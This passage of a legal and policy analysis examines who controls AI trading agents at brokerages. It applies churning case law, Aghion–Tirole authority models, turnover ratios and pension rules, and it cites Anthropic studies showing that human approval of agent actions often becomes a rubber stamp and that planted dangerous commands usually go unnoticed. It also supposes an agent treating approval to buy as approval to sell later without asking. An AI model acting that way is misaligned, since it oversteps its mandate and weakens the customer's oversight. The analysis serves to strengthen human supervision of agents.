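| Robinhood Agents | The customer's instruction and a model from Robinhood's menu | Approves it, if approvals are on | Hosting an agent, not advising |
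| Coinbase for Agents | The customer's instruction and an outside agent | Gives the agent permissions in advance | Account access within the customer's limits |
| Coinbase Advisor | Coinbase's own automated adviser | Approves every action | A registered investment adviser without discretion |
| Public's agents | The customer's instruction, which AI turns into planned transactions | Confirms the plan before the agent starts | Self-directed, recurring transactions |
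| Composer by SoFi | Rules that the customer builds with AI | Decides whether to automate the strategy | A tool for building and automating strategies |

In its *Form CRS* (2026), the summary that advisers must give retail clients, Coinbase Advisors says it gives only non-discretionary advice, so clients make the trades themselves. It must still act in the client's best interest. It charges no advisory fee but may share revenue with affiliates through which the client trades, a conflict it must disclose. It periodically reviews the language model's output but not clients' accounts. Coinbase for Agents, by contrast, can rebalance a whole portfolio over several months, buying when prices dip, but Coinbase has announced no adviser for it.

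Coinbase Advisors has the stricter duty even though it involves less discretion than Coinbase for Agents, because it supplies advice, and giving paid advice can make a firm an adviser even if it has no discretion. Coinbase Advisors is also a registered commodity trading advisor, which fits the CFTC's rule that a firm loses the exemption if it tailors advice to clients. With Coinbase for Agents, the customer's agent makes the judgments, and Coinbase provides access to the account. Discretion is decisive only when a firm that gives advice wants to rely on an exclusion.

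Public argues that its customers make the decisions. In *Agents the basics*, it tells them that agents are not giving investment advice because "you're choosing the strategy". Under its terms, the AI translates the customer's request into one or more confirmation screens, the customer reviews and confirms them, and the agent then carries out the transactions when their conditions are met. Public also makes customers responsible for checking completed trades and for judging whether an agent still suits them as their circumstances change.

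That describes the ROAR rule well. If the customer instead asked for dividend stocks, the AI would have to choose the companies, or ask for them, before the customer had a precise plan to confirm. Public's procedure shows the customer those choices before the first trade, unlike an agent that can pick new companies every morning. But after confirming the plan, the customer may not look at it again for months.

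SoFi's Composer works similarly. Users describe a strategy in plain language, test the resulting rules on past prices and decide whether to automate them. According to the Miami Herald's *SoFi Makes Major AI Investing Move*, SoFi's chief executive, Anthony Noto, said the aim was not to hand full control to an AI agent.

Even an AI tool without authority to trade can influence what customers buy. When Public launched an AI research assistant, almost half of the conversations were followed by a trade within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). Many of those customers were probably already considering a trade, so the figure does not show how many trades the assistant caused.

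The idea that customers direct the strategy fits Robinhood's marketing less well than Public's. In its May launch announcement, Robinhood wrote that an agent "can define strategies based on your investing and trading goals", and in one example the agent shifts a portfolio towards "the strongest opportunities" at regular intervals. Robinhood concedes in the disclosures at the foot of the announcement that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing". The September version can also run a strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps.

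Robinhood's pricing could raise another problem. Roberts reported that it planned to charge customers for in-app agents by the token, the unit of text AI companies use for billing, with one cheaper model free until the end of 2026. If an agent's output counted as Robinhood's advice, a separate charge for the agent might look like special compensation. Robinhood could reply that customers are paying for computing and would pay the same rate for a news summary.

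### Broker, developer and customer

On June 23, 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman put thirteen questions about agentic trading to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), asked for answers by July 31. Three of the questions go to the heart of classification:

- Question 6: does a customer's decision to use a third-party agent "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's own obligations, such as Regulation Best Interest, supervision and record-keeping?
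- Question 7: when would an AI agent or its developer have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person?
- Question 8: will agents, or those who provide or control them, have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records or take on fiduciary duties?

The members of Congress also asked whether the SEC had given any platform formal approval or guidance before launch, and whether it needed new powers. They urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology.

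*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported that the SEC had not publicly replied by mid-August to a letter from members of the minority party, which the agency is not obliged to answer. In October, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reported that the SEC's director of investment management had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, advice meant for firms that already know they are advisers.

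In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins spoke for himself and not for the Commission. He said that, as a general principle, firms must answer for the results of any tool they deploy and tell investors how they use it. He also said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, and he warned that opaque models make it harder to know how decisions are reached "and by whom".

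The principle works well for a firm that builds an agent and offers it to its own customers. Coinbase Advisors is plainly responsible for Coinbase Advisor. The principle should also cover Robinhood's in-app agents, despite the disclaimers. In the terms for employees testing its agent, Robinhood called it a "first-party experience" and said that it provided the platform, tools, skills and interface, while an outside company, then Anthropic, ran the model. Robinhood denied being the author of the model's output, but it chose to put the agent in its app, and a firm can deploy a tool without having written every part of it.

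With an outside agent, it is hard to say who deployed the tool. According to elmerdata.ai, the broker provides the account, a developer supplies the AI, and the customer connects them and authorises the agent to act. Suppose the owner of the $10,000 account connects Claude to Robinhood and types "Grow this $10,000", and the agent puts most of the money into three small companies. The broker, the developer and the customer could each plausibly argue that they did not make that decision.

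Robinhood built the tools through which the agent trades, can see every order, and already has duties as a broker, although it has a disclaimer about outside agents. Question 6 is whether those duties shrink when the customer brings the agent, which would mean a broker owes the customer less protection for the trades the customer understands least.

The developer has the best claim to have supplied the judgment, since the choice of companies came out of its model. According to Adoni, nine of ten major brokers and platforms that had opened to outside agents allowed Claude, so one developer may be supplying judgment to customers of many brokers. The Advisers Act applies to people in the business of advising others about securities. The developer can argue that it isn't in that business because it charges a general fee for a general-purpose product that also writes code and plans holidays. The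 argument would be weaker for a developer that marketed a model specifically for trading.

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers "are solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company in Australia, similarly said that people who give an agent permission are responsible for its actions as though they had acted themselves. This is a sound argument that the customer must pay for the three companies' shares. But a client who gives a human adviser full authority is also bound by the adviser's trades, and the adviser still owes that client a fiduciary duty.

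The older tests were easier to apply because a person chose the trades. In *Terry's Tips* the publisher wrote the recommendations, and in copy trading the platform repeats another trader's deals. An AI agent's trade can depend on the customer's wording, the developer's training, and the data and tools the broker provides, and a change in any of these might have produced a different portfolio. Aristidou told Adoni that the first decisive question in a lawsuit might be whether anyone could reconstruct what happened, which would require records of the original mandate, the data the agent received, the version that acted and the broker's controls. If the agent comes from outside the broker, two companies may hold those records, and neither necessarily has all of them.

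## When approving each action still leaves the agent in control

When a customer approves every trade, the customer formally makes every investment decision, whether an AI agent or a human broker proposed it. But American courts have sometimes found that a broker was really running the account, which lawyers call de facto control, even though the customer had agreed to the trades.

### Why customers had to prove control

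Most of these cases are about churning, which means trading a customer's account excessively to earn commissions. In *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co.* (1980), the Ninth Circuit said a customer must prove that the trading was excessive for the customer's objectives, that the broker controlled it, and that the broker either meant to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests.

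Control matters because heavy trading is not wrong in itself. Some customers want to gamble, and a broker who carries out their orders has earned the commissions. Customers who controlled the account therefore lose a churning claim even if they prove the trading was excessive. The newer Regulation Best Interest imposes duties on brokers whether or not they control the account, but a fraud claim for churning still requires control.

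Control is easy to prove if the customer gave the broker written authority to trade without asking. The disputes were about accounts in which the customer still had to approve each trade. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978), a federal judge in Michigan described a hybrid account, in which the broker "has usurped actual control over a technically non-discretionary account". That broker owes the customer the same fiduciary duties as if the customer had granted discretion from the start.

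### The four factors in *Leib*

Sheldon Leib, an accountant, opened his Merrill Lynch account in December 1971 with a $30,000 inheritance. His broker, John Kulhavi, suggested almost every stock Leib bought. Over the next 16 months, Leib bought nearly $300,000 of securities, paid more than $8,000 in commissions, and lost almost everything.

To decide who had controlled the account, the judge took four factors from earlier cases:

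- **The customer's age, education, intelligence and investment experience.** Courts were more likely to find that the broker had control if the customer was very young, old or financially naive.
- **Personal ties between customer and broker.** A friend is more likely to defer than someone in a purely business relationship.
- **Trades without prior approval.** Courts often treated these as a serious sign that the broker had taken over.
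- **How often the two discussed the account.** Frequent discussion usually showed that the customer had kept control.

All four went against Leib. He had taken courses in economics and finance, and his relationship with Kulhavi was strictly professional. The two men spoke by phone four or five times a day, and Leib approved every trade after discussing it. He also read his statements and asked about anything he didn't understand. The ideas were Kulhavi's, but this did not trouble the judge, because customers normally rely on brokers for recommendations and Leib had accepted these "independently and voluntarily".

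A broker can control a client's account even if the two speak often. In *Hecht v. Harris* (1970), which the judge discussed, a 77-year-old widow spoke to her broker several times a week and received a slip confirming each trade. The court still found that the broker had full control. She knew about most of the trades but not about the risks of trading so much.

### Customers who usually say yes

In 1971, Samuel Mihara, an aerospace engineer, gave Dean Witter $30,000 to invest as his broker recommended, subject to his own approval. He had two engineering degrees and had invested for ten years. He lost $46,464 on trades, and complained repeatedly to the broker and the office manager as the account shrank. A jury found for him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. The judges wrote that a broker has enough control "when the client routinely follows the recommendations of the broker".

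Mihara's situation was a lot like that of Leib, who also followed his broker's recommendations but lost his case. One difference is that Leib discussed every trade at length. Another is that the appeal judges in *Mihara* were reviewing a jury's verdict, while the judge in *Leib* weighed the evidence himself.

In *Carras v. Burns* (1975), decided before *Mihara*, the Fourth Circuit held that control depends on whether the customer can independently evaluate the broker's suggestions, given the information available and his ability to interpret it. A customer who can do so keeps control even if he goes along with the broker. The sentence from *Mihara*, taken literally, would instead make approval rates decisive, so a customer who accepted nearly every proposal would have lost control, however carefully he had considered each one. *Carras* concerned the estate of Gus Carras, an active investor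 whose son Bill approved all the trades after Gus died. The trial judge's questions to the jury suggested that the family had to prove both that they were not competent to manage the account and that they had given the broker sole control. The appeal judges rejected this and ordered a new trial. If a customer cannot evaluate the broker's suggestions, his lack of competence may be enough for a court to infer that the broker had control.

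Two years after *Mihara*, the Ninth Circuit adopted the same test in *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs & Co.* (1982) and called the earlier sentence shorthand for a more complicated idea. Merrill Follansbee, a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree, usually took his broker's advice, but he also turned some of it down, suggested investments of his own and valued his portfolio every week. He put $10,000 into a cattle-feeding venture against the broker's advice, after misstating his tax bracket to qualify. The court held that a customer controls the account as long as he has the capacity to say yes or no.

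The *Carras* rule makes sense for deciding who should bear a loss. Without it, an experienced investor could accept advice without reading it, keep the gains and sue over the losses. The rule is less helpful for measuring how much discretion an agent exercised, because it treats an able customer who approves 50 trades without looking at them as having kept control, even though somebody else chose the trades.

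A customer's capacity to judge trades also depends on what the broker proposes. Dudley Wayne Williams, a customer in the SEC's *In the Matter of Ralph Calabro, Jason Konner, and Dimitrios Koutsoubos* (2015), was a retired professor who had taught statistics and business courses. His previous broker had held his securities for ten years on average. Calabro moved him into options and short sales, which are bets that a share price will fall. Williams never suggested or rejected a trade. He knew roughly how a short sale made money, but the SEC found that he could not judge Calabro's strategy, partly because he lacked the computerised data needed to follow it.

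The SEC also relied on trades that Calabro made without asking. Calabro usually called before opening a short position but much less often before closing one, because he regarded the two as a single "connected" trade. Williams learned of many trades from the confirmation slips, and the SEC held that finding out afterwards is not control. An AI agent could easily make the same assumption as Calabro and treat a customer's approval to buy shares as approval to sell them a week later.

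### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem inside companies. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A board may have the right to reject any plan, but if only the managers understand the plans, the managers have real authority.

In their model, a principal and a (human) agent look into several possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The parameter *α* measures how well the agent's favourite serves the principal. If her best project is worth *B* and becoming informed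 costs her *g*, her expected payoff is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*

The first term is her gain from choosing for herself, and the second is her gain from approving a proposal she can't judge. Approving blindly is sensible here as long as *α* is above zero, so a principal can lose real authority without being careless. Aghion and Tirole showed that principals lose more of it when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both are likely with an agent that sends dozens of proposals a day about prices that move every second.

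The model also shows why an approval rate is hard to interpret. In its simplest case only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the probability that the principal and the agent prefer the same one. She then rejects a proposal only if she is informed and they disagree. As an illustration that goes beyond the paper, this gives:

approval rate = 1 − *E*(1 − *α*)

Suppose the approval rate is 95%. The principal may have studied every proposal and found that 95% of them were what she wanted (*E* = 1, *α* = 0.95). Or she may have studied one in ten and approved the rest unexamined, while only half of the agent's proposals suited her (*E* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5). In the second case, the agent has settled nine decisions out of ten, but nobody could tell that from the approval rate alone.

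In the model, *α* is below one because the agent wants something else, such as an easier project. An AI agent's *α* could also be below one because it misunderstands what its principal means by a dividend stock.

A forum post, *Rubber stamp errors*, adds that a principal who almost never refuses may still be powerful if the possibility of refusal keeps the agent from proposing anything she would dislike. An AI agent that can see past refusals might likewise stop suggesting tobacco companies to a customer who has turned down three of them. Her approval rate would then rise because she had used her control.

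### What a platform could record

Courts had to reconstruct these relationships from people's memories and paper records. In *Carras* each side said the other had initiated the trading, and in *Leib* the two men disagreed about who had made most of the phone calls. An agent platform can log much of this information as it happens. The table matches the courts' questions to data that a platform could keep. The matching is illustrative, and no court or regulator has adopted it as a test.

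| What courts asked | What a platform could record | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who thought of the trades? | Whether a company first appeared in the customer's message or the agent's proposal | Kulhavi proposed nearly everything, and Leib still kept control |
| Did the customer ever refuse or change a trade? | Approval rate, and edits to the company, amount or price | A good agent gives the customer few reasons to refuse |
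| Did the customer consider each trade? | Time from proposal to approval, and any questions asked | Experts decide quickly, and a slow customer may have put the phone down |
| What did the customer know? | The exact approval screen, and which details the customer opened | The customer may not have understood the details |
| Could the customer judge the advice? | Experience with similar investments before using the agent | Account forms can be wrong: Williams said that his overstated his experience |
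| Did the broker trade without asking? | Orders placed with no approval, or before it | An earlier, broader approval may have covered them |

Edits are probably better evidence of a customer's involvement than approvals are. A customer who cuts an order from $500 to $200, or swaps one company for another, has plainly made part of the decision, but one who changes nothing may have agreed with the whole proposal or approved it without reading it.

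The source of the idea is hard to log because it appears only in the conversation, not in the order record, and the conversation can be ambiguous. If a customer asks for "something like Ford" and the agent suggests General Motors, both have contributed to the choice.

The content of the approval screen matters because the test in *Carras* depends on what the customer could judge from the information available. A screen that shows a company's name, a price and a number of shares lets the customer check the order against a spending cap, but it doesn't show which companies the agent rejected or how often it has traded that month. Similarly, the confirmation slips in *Hecht* and *Mihara* showed what the customers had bought, but the courts held that this did not put them on notice of excessive trading. A customer can approve 40 reasonable trades one at a time without ever deciding to trade that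 often.

### How people supervise coding agents

Brokerages have published little about how customers respond to agents' proposals. The best public data concerns software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model, from two sources. One was Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program) made through the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably link those calls into sessions, so the researchers studied each one separately. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

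At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

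Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The company acknowledged another possible explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input. Still, the figures make it unlikely that people who switch off approvals simply stop supervising.

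Other figures show how long and how independently Claude worked:

- The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.
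- On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than users interrupted it.
- In the sample of tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Like a high approval rate, the fall in interventions could mean either that staff had less to correct or that they were checking less. The rising success rate favours the first explanation. How long an agent works is no better a measure of discretion, since even the ROAR rule could run for months.

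The study covers only one company's models over a few months, and Claude's classifications could be wrong. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and finance for only a few percent. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Claude rated this group 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic also noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. Investors cannot test a share purchase in the same way before making it.

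Outside researchers can't easily check such findings, because the vendor holds the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR.

### Who made which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) came closer to counting delegated decisions. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

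On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The Ford order would split decisions similarly, while "Grow this $10,000" would leave most of the planning to the agent too. A single percentage for the whole session would hide this difference, especially if execution involved many more decisions than planning.

Claude took about 16 actions per user prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. But users whom the classifier rated as experts also set off more actions per prompt than novices did, about 12 compared with about five. A long run of unsupervised actions can therefore follow a precise instruction from an expert, just as a sophisticated investor can leave much of the work to a broker and keep control.

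The method could be applied to trading, but the results would depend on whether a plan that the agent proposed and the user accepted counts as the agent's decision or the user's. The classifier will miss de facto control if all such plans count as the user's, and will find it even in Leib's account if they all count as the agent's.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex. The gap may also reflect that most single actions are routine, while a plan gives the user much more to disagree with. Either way, it suggests that an investment agent could give customers more say by asking them to approve a strategy than by asking about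 every order.

To find out what people miss, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, which blocks actions it classifies as destructive or unauthorised, stopped 89% of the same commands.

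Anthropic published these results while replacing manual approval with the checker as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful with their savings. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous.

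A checker of this kind doesn't give the decision back to the user. It could stop an agent from emptying an account into a stranger's wallet, but it would have no basis for blocking the agent's choice of one dividend stock over another.

Code review may show a similar decline in attention. A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), describes a study of over 11,000 reviews of AI agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Like any approval rate, these figures are ambiguous, because better code could also explain both changes.

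### Testing attention with planted errors

As the experiment with the testers suggests, a platform could resolve that ambiguity by planting proposals that an attentive customer would certainly reject. It would then know that the customer had a reason to say no.

Ruth and Owen are invented customers whose agents may buy shares only in dividend-paying companies and may put at most $500 into each. Each customer receives 200 proposals, ten of which the platform has altered to break the mandate, for example by raising an order to $800 or choosing a company that pays no dividend. The platform will block those ten even if the customer approves them.

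| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals approved | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Planted errors rejected | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Ordinary proposals rejected | 1 of 190 (0.5%) | 9 of 190 (4.7%) |
| Difference between the two rejection rates | 89 points | 5 points |

Ruth's approvals are good evidence that she checks what she approves, but Owen's are not, and his agent has in effect chosen most of his portfolio. The rejection rate for ordinary proposals also matters, because a customer who rejected everything would catch all ten errors without reading any of them. Owen is only slightly more likely to reject an error than an ordinary proposal.

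In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an informed principal is sure to reject a planted error. The share of planted errors a principal rejects is therefore a rough estimate of *E*, the probability that the principal is informed. The approval rate could not provide this estimate, which is 0.9 for Ruth and 0.1 for Owen.

Ten errors are enough to show that Ruth and Owen differ, but too few to measure either one's detection rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100% for Ruth, and from almost zero to about 45% for Owen. The test could not reliably distinguish a customer who caught six errors from one who caught eight. In the experiment with the coding testers, each person was given only one planted error, so the results measure attention only for the group as a whole.

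The choice of errors also limits what the test can measure. Anyone who remembers the mandate can spot an $800 order, but spotting a company whose dividend is about to collapse takes financial judgment, and experts may disagree about whether the purchase is a mistake. A customer could therefore catch every breach of the cap without knowing whether the agent chooses well. Single bad orders also wouldn't test for the problem in *Mihara*, where the harm came from the amount of trading. To test for that, the platform would have to plant a series of proposals that each look reasonable but add up to far more trading than the customer wanted.

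If the approval screen leaves out the dividend, a customer may miss an error that a better screen would have revealed. A low score can therefore be the platform's fault. Planting errors also means showing customers false proposals about their own money, so a platform would presumably need their consent in advance. Customers who know about the test may pay more attention than usual.

Even a reliable result would not settle who legally controlled the account. If Owen were an accountant, like Leib, who could have judged every proposal but didn't bother, he would probably have kept control under *Carras*, and a churning claim would fail. If he missed the errors because he could not understand the proposals, the same score would support a finding that he had lost control.

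## Frequency: how often the agent decides without asking

Planting errors in an agent's proposals can show whether a customer checks them, but measuring how much the agent decides between checks requires counting its decisions. An agent told to buy dividend stocks might make a thousand tool calls, place fifty orders and end up with shares in ten companies. A platform could report any of these numbers as the agent's activity, but only the number of companies is close to the number of choices the customer delegated.

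### What counts as one decision

Brokers often split a large purchase into small orders to avoid pushing up the price. The customer has delegated the same choice whether the broker sends one order or fifty, but counting orders would make a broker who sends fifty look fifty times as independent as one who sends a single order.

METR, which tests AI models, has a related problem when it measures the length of tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Researchers who count an agent's decisions have to avoid the reverse mistake of counting one choice as many.

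US pension regulations offer a starting point because they list what a customer must specify for a broker to be merely carrying out an order. Under the eCFR's *Definition of "Fiduciary"*, a broker does not become a pension plan's fiduciary just by executing its order if the order specifies the security, a price range, a minimum or maximum quantity, and a period of no more than five business days. "Buy 10 shares of Ford today" specifies all of these except a price range.

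The following counting rules are illustrative. They were made for this reference, and no court or regulator uses them.

- A choice counts only if the principal left it open. Price look-ups, simulated orders and trades dictated by the principal's own rule do not count.
- Everything the agent settles about one purchase or sale, such as the security, amount, time and price, counts as one delegated decision. All the orders that carry it out belong to that decision, provided the agent recorded the total amount before placing the first one.
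- Buying and later selling count as two decisions, unless the principal settled both in advance.
- A policy that the agent adopts, such as buying only companies with ten years of dividends, counts once. Trades that follow from it automatically do not count again.

Unless the total is recorded beforehand, a firm could later describe any series of trades as a single plan. Closing a short position is a separate decision from opening it, because the timing determines whether the client makes or loses money. Calabro, Williams's broker, regarded the two as one "connected" trade, and could have used that argument to reduce the 271 purchases and sales in Williams's account to perhaps half as many decisions. An agent that buys $10 of a company's stock every minute with no planned total also makes a new decision each time, since any purchase could be its last.

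Decisions to do nothing are harder to count. An agent that reviews a portfolio every minute of a 6.5-hour trading day and leaves it alone has arguably decided to hold it 390 times. If these decisions are included, they could make up most of the total, but leaving them out would hide the fact that the agent could have sold everything at any point. It seems best to record reviews separately.

### Turnover, costs and holding periods

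Regulators already measure how fast brokers trade, because they need to detect churning. Brown (1996), in *Churning*, gives formulas for the two main ratios, where *N* is the number of months examined:

turnover ratio = (total purchases × 12) ÷ (average equity × *N*)

cost-to-equity ratio = (total costs × 12) ÷ (average equity × *N*)

Equity is what the customer would have left after selling everything and repaying any loans. A turnover ratio of 1 means the broker replaced the whole portfolio once in a year. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account must earn to break even. Brown prefers to count only commissions as costs, but a broader version also counts fees and interest on borrowed money.

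Williams's account shows how the turnover and cost-to-equity ratios are related. Over twelve months he paid $297,515 in commissions and fees, and an expert witness calculated a turnover ratio of 8 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 22.9%. Dividing the costs by 22.9% gives an average equity of about $1.3 million, and multiplying that by 8 gives purchases of about $10.4 million. Each complete turnover therefore cost Williams about 2.9% of his average equity.

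Analysts also look at holding periods, the time between buying a security and selling it. In a fully invested account, the average holding period in months is roughly 12 divided by the turnover ratio. A ratio of 8 means a holding period of about six weeks, although the conversion is approximate for Williams because Calabro traded options and sold shares short. Williams's previous broker held securities for ten years on average, which corresponds to a turnover of about 0.1.

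The SEC has held that a turnover ratio of 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, generally indicates excessive trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, uses the same figures in *Regulatory Notice 18-13*. Neither treats them as firm limits. The SEC has found excessive trading at a turnover of 3.3 and, in another case, at costs of about 12%, because a retired customer who needs the money can tolerate less trading than a speculator. Brown describes a "2-4-6" guideline, under which a ratio above 2 suggests active trading, 4 creates a presumption of excess, and anything above 6 is conclusive. In one disciplinary case, FINRA (2021) reported turnover ratios of 16 to 33 and costs of 69% to 176% of equity, far above all of these thresholds.

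Brown thought the guideline too generous to brokers, since professionally managed mutual funds in a 1990 study had an average turnover of only 0.8. He also argued that costs are a better measure than turnover. In 23 churning cases he examined, turnover explained only about half the variation in commission costs, because some securities are much more expensive to trade than others. He suggested treating commissions above 12% of equity as excessive, since shares had returned about 12% a year over the long run and an account with higher costs could not reliably make money.

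An AI agent can have a high turnover ratio and a cost-to-equity ratio near zero. Suppose an agent in a $10,000 account sells $500 of shares every trading day and buys $500 of others, through a broker that charges no commission. Over 252 trading days it buys $126,000 of shares, for a turnover of 12.6, while its cost-to-equity ratio stays close to zero. If the customer pays $20 a month for the AI model, that adds 2.4% of equity a year, or 48% in a $500 account. A subscription billed by another company would not appear in the broker's records.

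New accounts can also produce a false alarm. An agent that invests the whole $10,000 once, in its first month, has an annualised turnover of 12 for that month but 1 for the full year.

A more basic weakness of the ratios as measures of discretion is that they can show that somebody traded too much, but not who decided to. An agent told to grow $10,000 could put it all into one small company and leave it there. Its turnover would be 1 in the first year and zero in the next, below every threshold, though it had chosen the entire portfolio. Brown points out that selling options and letting them expire produces no turnover, because the formula counts only purchases. But a customer who picks every trade herself can reach a turnover of 20.

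### Continuous and regular management

Investment advisers in the United States register using Form ADV, where they must report how much money they manage. The total helps determine whether they register with the SEC or a state. An account counts towards the total only if the adviser provides "continuous and regular supervisory or management services".

The instructions to the SEC's *Form ADV* describe two ways to meet this test. The adviser can have discretionary authority over the account and provide ongoing management. An adviser without discretionary authority can still qualify if it has an ongoing responsibility to recommend specific investments that suit the client and to arrange the trades the client accepts.

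Under the instructions, a service can be continuous and regular even if trades are infrequent, as in a "buy and hold" strategy. But an adviser fails the test if they divide up a client's money once and do not monitor it afterwards, give advice only when asked, or review and adjust the account on a fixed date each quarter. The contract and the form of payment also matter, though an adviser's actual practices can outweigh the contract's terms.

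An agent that buys an index fund and then watches the account for a year, ready to sell, resembles a buy-and-hold adviser. An agent that buys the same fund and shuts down resembles an adviser who makes a single allocation. Their trading records would be identical, and they would differ only in whether they kept reviewing the account and had the authority to trade. Requiring the customer to approve each trade would not necessarily end the agent's ongoing role, because an agent that keeps proposing trades and places those the customer accepts works much like an adviser without discretion.

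The solely incidental test determines whether a broker has become an adviser, while Form ADV deals with how much an adviser manages. A broker who fails the test by rearranging a whole portfolio once a quarter may therefore not be managing it continuously in Form ADV's sense.

### Regular advice about pensions

Pension law makes frequency part of the test itself, but only for people who lack discretion. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) imposes fiduciary duties on anyone who gives a pension plan investment advice for a fee. The Department of Labor's *1975 Fiduciary Rule* (1975) set out when advice is enough to trigger them. An adviser without discretion must meet all five of these conditions:

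1. The adviser gives advice on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them.
2. The advice comes "on a regular basis".
3. Both sides have an agreement or understanding about it.
4. They understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. The advice is tailored to the plan's needs.

An adviser with discretionary authority or control over the plan's purchases and sales needs to meet only the first condition. The rule applies "whether or not pursuant to agreement", so it can cover discretion the adviser exercises as well as discretion the adviser was granted. By this logic, an agent that trades without asking could create a fiduciary duty with its first trade, whereas an agent that proposes trades for approval would have to do so regularly before anyone owed a fiduciary duty for its advice. Someone would still have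 to decide which person or firm was acting through the software and whether that person or firm had received a fee.

The words "regular basis" have caused decades of argument because of rollovers, in which people move savings from a workplace pension to an individual retirement account (IRA). A rollover may be the largest financial decision a person makes, but an adviser may recommend it only once. In 2016 the Labor Department dropped the frequency condition, partly to cover such advice, but the Fifth Circuit struck down the new rule in 2018. In 2020 the department argued that a rollover recommendation could be the first in a regular series. Judges in two cases, including *American Securities Association v. United States Department of Labor* (Middle District of Florida, 2023), held that this interpretation did not fit the 1975 test.

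A broader rule followed in 2024 but never came into force. Two federal courts in Texas vacated it in March 2026, and the Department of Labor (2026) restored the five-part test on March 18, with no current plans to write another rule. The change took effect on April 20 (IFEBP, *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary*, 2026). The department also withdrew its 2020 explanation of "regular basis" (Groom Law Group, *DOL rolls back 2024 fiduciary rule*, 2026). The restored rule doesn't specify how many recommendations make advice regular.

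### Decisions per intervention

For an AI agent, the calendar is a poor basis for a rate. Ten decisions in a day mean one thing if the owner considered something after each of them and another if the owner was asleep. An illustrative alternative, again made for this reference, is:

decisions per intervention = *D* ÷ *I*

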